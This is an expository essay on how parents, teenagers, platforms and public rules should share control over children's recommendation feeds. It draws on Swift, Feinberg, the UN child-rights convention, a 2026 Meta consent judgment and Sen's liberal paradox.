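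In *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, the political philosopher Adam Swift asks why parents should raise children at all, when state employees or even robots might do it. He answers that children need a close relationship with particular adults who love them and have authority over them, partly because they learn self-control from people they identify with. Someone who picked bedtime stories by following an official manual could hardly provide that relationship. Parents therefore need some discretion that nobody monitors, and choosing a family's Friday film seems to be the same kind of decision as choosing a bedtime story.

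But the argument limits parents too, because it gives them only the rights that this relationship requires. Swift regards a parent as a fiduciary, someone who has a duty to act in another person's interests, like a doctor or lawyer. According to *Special Agents*, which also discusses this model, fiduciaries lose their discretion if they stop fulfilling their duties. For Swift, a parent's duties include helping the child learn to make independent decisions. In *Family Values*, Brighouse and Swift conclude that a child's interest in autonomy severely limits a parent's right to shape the child's values.

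In *Why the Family?*, Ferracioli (2015) objects that the interests Brighouse and Swift rely on don't account for the different stages of childhood or for different cultures. A 6-year-old needs someone else to choose, but by 16 the same child may need practice in choosing. Defenders of the fiduciary view can reply that a duty to build independence already requires parents to hand over control. This is a good reply, but it means a parent who restricts a 15-year-old's feed should be able to explain how that helps the teenager.

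### The case for a growing say

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which the United States has signed but not ratified, recognizes both parents' guidance and children's own rights. Under Article 5, states must respect that guidance when it is consistent with the child's "evolving capacities". Article 13 gives children a right to seek and receive information of all kinds. States may limit this right only by law and where necessary for aims such as public health. Under Article 17, states should ensure that children can get material from diverse sources, especially material that promotes their health and well-being, and should encourage guidelines against harmful material.

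The UN committee that monitors the treaty applied these rights to digital services in its General Comment 25 (2021). The committee says parents' monitoring should be proportionate and suit the child's evolving capacities. It also says recommender systems shouldn't put paid content with a commercial or political motive ahead of children's choices or their right to information.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued instead, in a 1980 essay, that children have a "right to an open future". As *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains, Feinberg distinguished children's rights to things such as food and care from "rights-in-trust", which are adult freedoms that somebody must protect until the child grows up. For example, a parent who never lets a child learn to read takes away choices the child would have had as an adult.

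Feinberg's argument gives a 14-year-old less power than it may seem to, because a trustee also protects the future adult from the child's own choices. The argument could justify turning off a feed the teenager loves. It's also unclear how to count options, since years of violin practice open some futures and close others. Millum's *No right to an open future* argues that there is no distinct right of this kind, and that the sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other rights.

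Defenders of Feinberg's "right to an open future" could ask whether the child will know about real alternatives and be able to judge them, instead of counting the child's options. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child provides a better basis for giving teenagers a say now, because its right to information applies before adulthood.

A 14-year-old may be able to choose sensible topics and still be bad at closing the app at midnight. This is a reason to give teenagers control of topics earlier than control of autoplay, and it is a response to adults who will object that teenagers lack the self-control to manage a feed.

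### The case for the platform

Somebody has to choose among millions of posts, and a company can employ specialists and look across many accounts to notice problems no parent could see. A stronger argument for leaving the choice to the company is that government control may be worse, because officials who can dictate what a service recommends can also bury material they dislike. EFF, a persistent critic of Meta, makes a version of this argument about the Meta consent judgment. It says Meta will now lack First Amendment defenses it could once have used to protect its decisions about what to show.

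However, a teenager whose friends all use Instagram can't leave it as easily as a family can switch newspapers. Companies also misuse their discretion. EFF says Meta has used its rule on restricted goods to justify removing information about abortion medication. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that Facebook shouldn't make so many important decisions about free expression and safety on its own.

A defender could answer that a poor private editor is still safer than a government one because other services can choose differently, which limits the damage from a mistake. This argument is persuasive for decisions about which lawful posts a service carries, but much less so for whether videos start automatically or how much a pause counts in ranking a 14-year-old's feed. A company expresses little opinion about any post through those settings, and a family could control them without changing the company's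 editorial rules.

### The case for a public floor

A public floor is a minimum protection that applies whatever the parent or child wants. One reason for a floor is that families may have made their choices on bad information. The lawsuit behind the judgment alleged that Meta built features that drove compulsive use and that it misled families about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta denied breaking the law. If the states were right, leaving the matter to parents wouldn't have been enough, because parents didn't know what they were agreeing to.

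A floor also protects children whose parents are absent or overwhelmed. And one family's decision affects others, as the Australian survey suggested.

The judgment makes Meta's promises legally binding (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026), but much of it isn't a floor in this sense, because a parent can lift the daily limit and the night block. In *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial*, the 5Rights Foundation criticizes the deal for relying on access restrictions and optional features instead of fixing the engagement-driven design by default.

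The main danger of a floor is that the public may set it badly, and then no family can opt out. Under the judgment, a state can go to court at once if it believes that a threat to public health or safety requires immediate action. This is part of why EFF fears pressure on Meta to hide posts about sexual health.

Teenagers, the people most affected, also had little part in writing the terms. In the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which the Oregon Department of Justice posted, the states and Meta call the process fair because experienced lawyers negotiated for more than two years, with technical experts on both sides. The motion doesn't mention consulting teenagers. Platformer argues that Congress, rather than a group of companies, should decide whether apps may send teenagers notifications after 10 p.m. Congress debates in public, although teenagers can't vote for its members.

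These objections support a narrow floor more than no floor. A rule against autoplay for young children, or against recommending videos of real killings, gives officials little room to suppress a subject. A floor can also limit both parents and officials by guaranteeing access to health information, for example.

### A 15-year-old with a question about contraception

Suppose a 15-year-old wants to learn about contraception, and a parent has blocked the subject with a keyword filter.

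EFF objects to the judgment, arguing that the time limits treat teenagers' social media use as mostly frivolous, although many use it for research or activism. It would rather let users of every age decide for themselves whether to use time limits and similar tools. EFF also says that supervision may work for a teenager who has a safe relationship with a parent but is "obviously not good at all" for one who doesn't.

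The attorneys general want to reduce compulsive use and stop Meta from misleading families. Neither aim requires hiding facts about contraception, so the two sides are closer on this case than their statements suggest. The danger is that a cautious company could stretch the judgment's content categories, such as nudity or restricted goods, to cover sexual health.

The notices to parents are another problem. The judgment's search alerts don't cover contraception, but a supervising parent gets a daily notice when the teenager first exchanges messages with any adult, with a link to that adult's profile. If the adult works for a sexual health charity, the link could reveal what the teenager was asking about. EFF adds that the states haven't promised not to seek the data Meta must keep, which could matter in a state that prosecutes people over abortion.

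The parent may reasonably worry that social media is full of bad medical advice, but that justifies steering the teenager to reliable sources, not blocking the whole subject. A similar dispute arose in the English case *Gillick* (1985), when a mother objected to doctors giving contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. The House of Lords ruled that a child with enough understanding could consent alone. General Comment 25 likewise says that online counseling and preventive services shouldn't need a parent's permission.

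A teenager should be able to look up health information without a parent being notified. Parents have a stronger claim to control recommendations, because these can raise a subject the child hasn't searched for and then keep returning to it. A service could let searches reach vetted health sources despite a content filter and leave those searches out of the viewing history, which would also keep the subject off the family television.

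### A 10-year-old who likes violent films

Suppose a parent wants to let a 10-year-old watch *The Dark Knight*. The American and German film boards disagreed about it, so the public has no single standard to insist on. The parent knows how the child reacts to such films and can stop this one partway through. A minimum standard might still exclude footage of real killings or sexual violence, but it's hard to see why it should exclude this film.

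A child's say matters mainly as a right to refuse. A 10-year-old who asks to watch a film may misjudge how frightening it will be, but knows how frightening it is by the time they ask to turn it off.

When a parent lets a child watch one film, the service shouldn't treat that as permission to recommend others. If a service has 400 films with the same rating and the parent can allow this one only by raising the profile's age limit, the parent has to allow all 400. The service can then recommend whichever of them the child is most likely to watch, including when the parent is out. It would be better to let the parent approve a single title and keep it out of the viewing history, so that it doesn't affect later recommendations.

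### A household that wants a narrower feed

Suppose a religious family wants a feed without dating, magic or swearing, and no preset comes close to that. The parents might reasonably complain that the company built its own values into the presets and called them age-appropriate.

Swift gives religious parents considerable support. Parents who had to hide their faith would be more distant from their children, so they must be free to say prayers and keep food rules at home. Someone who believes that a child's salvation is at stake can't simply set that belief aside. But Swift thinks parents exceed their authority when they deliberately try to influence a child's religious views, even if the child could still develop autonomy. Children also need to encounter other beliefs at suitable ages and be able to adopt them without too much emotional distress.

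It's hard to say where sharing a faith ends and deliberate shaping begins. Brighouse and Swift, in *Family Values Reconsidered*, acknowledge that their views about parents' rights to shape values are somewhat unclear. Swift also accepts that a deeper objection can't be argued away. Some parents, religious or atheist, care more that a child holds the right beliefs than that the child can judge those beliefs. A law that enforced Swift's view would impose one side of that disagreement.

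A company can let households filter a child's feed without deciding whose values should prevail. Swift worries that religious schools reduce all children's contact with people from different homes, but a filter on one child's feed doesn't change what other children see. Without the filter, engagement ranking would still narrow the child's feed. An atheist household could also use the filter to remove sermons.

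How far the parents' values should prevail depends heavily on the child's age. For a 6-year-old, an allowlist of religious cartoons seems no more troubling than a shelf of religious picture books. But a filter that removes every mention of gay people could harm a gay 15-year-old, and the parents may have chosen it to keep that material from their child. A 15-year-old should be able to see what the filter removes, search beyond it and reach counseling services without the parents' permission.

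### Sen's liberal paradox

A family can't settle all these disputes by letting everyone control their own viewing and accepting any change that all its members prefer. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule can guarantee both, using an example about controlling what other people read.

There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude and a lewd man, as Sen calls them, rank three outcomes. Econlib sets out their preferences in a table like this one:

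| Choice | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody reads it (*c*) | Prude reads it (*a*) |
| Second | Prude reads it (*a*) | Lewd reads it (*b*) |
| Third | Lewd reads it (*b*) | Nobody reads it (*c*) |

The prude would rather read the book than expose the other man to it. The lewd man enjoys the thought of the prude having to read it. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. The only difference between *a* and *c* is whether the prude reads the book, so that choice belongs to the prude. The prude prefers *c*, so *c* ranks above *a*.
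2. The only difference between *b* and *c* is whether the lewd man reads it. He prefers *b*, so *b* ranks above *c*.
3. Both prefer *a* to *b*. Under the Pareto principle, which says that a unanimous preference should prevail, *a* ranks above *b*.

Together, the rules put *c* above *a*, *a* above *b*, and *b* above *c*, so whatever the group picks, another option ranks higher. More generally, Sen's theorem shows that no method that works for every possible set of preferences can both respect unanimity and give even two people one protected choice each.

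The same problem can arise in a family if the novel is a frank drama about teenage sex, the prude is a parent and the lewd man is a 15-year-old. The parent would rather watch it than let the teenager do so, and the teenager thinks the parent is the one who needs to see it. If each controls only their own viewing, the teenager watches and the parent doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse.

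They could agree that the parent watches the drama and the teenager gives it up. But the parent would then have to check that the teenager kept the agreement, which brings back the problem of monitoring.

The paradox arises only when both people care about what the other watches, so it applies to fewer family arguments than it may seem to. Suppose the teenager wants to see the drama and doesn't care whether the parent does. The teenager then prefers *b* to *a*, so there is no unanimous preference and no cycle. The two still disagree, but the rules allow a consistent ranking in which the outcome where the teenager watches comes first.

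The theorem also does not settle the moral question of whether a 15-year-old should have a protected choice, since it assumes that two people have one. If the parent has authority over everyone's viewing, the contradiction disappears and nobody watches.

Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, think a person is free when nobody has arbitrary power to interfere with them. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, shows that this definition also leads to a version of Sen's paradox. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for combining preferences than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices.

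A household recommender should separate what people want to watch from what they want others to watch. If it simply adds up everyone's satisfaction, a strong enough wish to control someone else's viewing can outweigh that person's own choice.

### Ways to settle the conflict

Families, companies and legislatures can divide authority by subject, transfer it to children as they get older, require joint consent, or set a public minimum standard and leave the rest to the household. The table applies each procedure to the test cases.

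| Procedure | Contraception search at 15 | Violent film at 10 | Narrower religious feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by subject | The teenager decides, if health is the teenager's subject | The parent decides | The parent decides, except on the child's subjects |
| Age-graded transfer | The teenager decides, if the handover comes by 15 | The parent decides | The parent decides at 6, the teenager mostly at 16 |
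| Joint consent | The starting setting stays unless both agree | The child watches if both agree | The starting setting stays unless both agree |
| Public floor, household choice above it | The teenager can search, if the floor guarantees access | The parent decides, except on extreme material | The parent decides, down to the guaranteed access |

Dividing authority by subject protects the matters a teenager most needs to keep private. But somebody has to sort the videos, and a classifier may label a video about puberty as nudity when a doctor would consider it health information. This procedure also gives each person protected choices, so it can produce the kind of outcome Sen described, where everyone would prefer another available outcome.

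Giving children control in stages as they get older fits the Convention best. Under *Gillick*, a doctor can talk to a girl and judge what she understands, but a platform usually has only an age, and perhaps a false one. Fixed ages are crude, but they spare teenagers an intrusive test of maturity. Teenagers can gain control one setting at a time, for example choosing topics at 13 and their content setting at 16. Meta has instead moved toward a single handover at 18.

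Joint consent gives great power to whoever chooses the default setting, even though it sounds like the fairest option. If either person can veto a change, the one who prefers the default can always keep it, whether the app opens on recommended videos or friends' posts. Joint consent also fails a 15-year-old with a question about contraception, who would have to ask permission from the person they want to keep the question from. It works better for things like a later weekend limit, where both sides have something to trade.

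A public floor doesn't by itself settle arguments between a parent and a teenager, because it leaves open who decides everything above it. It therefore works best with an age-graded transfer. The floor would rule out the worst material and guarantee access to health information, and control of the remaining settings would pass gradually from parent to child. Some families would find the schedule too fast or too slow, but they could agree to hand over control early.

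### Building several people's values into a ranking

Engineers who want to include more than one party's values must first ask "valuable to whom?", as Stray and colleagues put it. They compiled a list of values for recommender systems from earlier work and a workshop that drew on about 100 organizations. The list includes privacy, safety, self-expression and tradition, which can easily conflict within a household. Of the 29 participants who described themselves in a survey, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, and almost all were based in the United States. Families were represented only by people who attended for other reasons.

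A company could ask families more directly. In the 2019 WeBuildAI project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations each helped build a model of how they thought the charity should choose who gets a delivery. The models then ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by a points vote. A video service could have parents, teenagers and pediatricians rank sample feeds in the same way before it chose its defaults. It would need to ask teenagers separately about their own feeds, because the adults could otherwise outvote them.

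*Designing Child-Centered Content Exposure and Moderation* (Saldías, 2024) proposes letting families set a "media diet". Parents could ask for less of some things, such as drinking and consumerism, and more of others, such as positive role models, rather than block a subject. The software would have to explain its decisions in terms parents could understand. In the paper's example, the parents of a 14-year-old girl notice that her feed is filling up with posts about drinking and consumerism, and want to know whether the posts encourage or criticize such behavior.

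Saldías recognizes that parents might use this to force a child down a particular path, so their choices affect Laura's feed only to some extent. The paper doesn't say how much. Suppose 40 of every 100 recommendations show drinking or consumerism, and the parents control 30 of the 100 places. If they fill those 30 with other things and the remaining 70 keep the same mix as before, the number showing drinking or consumerism falls from 40 to 28. The parents have changed the feed noticeably, but Laura can still come across things they wouldn't have chosen.

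That limit suits matters of taste better than matters of safety. If the 40 recommendations promoted self-harm, 28 would still be far too many, so a minimum public standard has to apply to all 100 places. The parents' share could shrink as Laura gets older, from 30 places at 14 to none at 18. She should be able to see which places her parents control, or she might mistake their wishes for her own interests.
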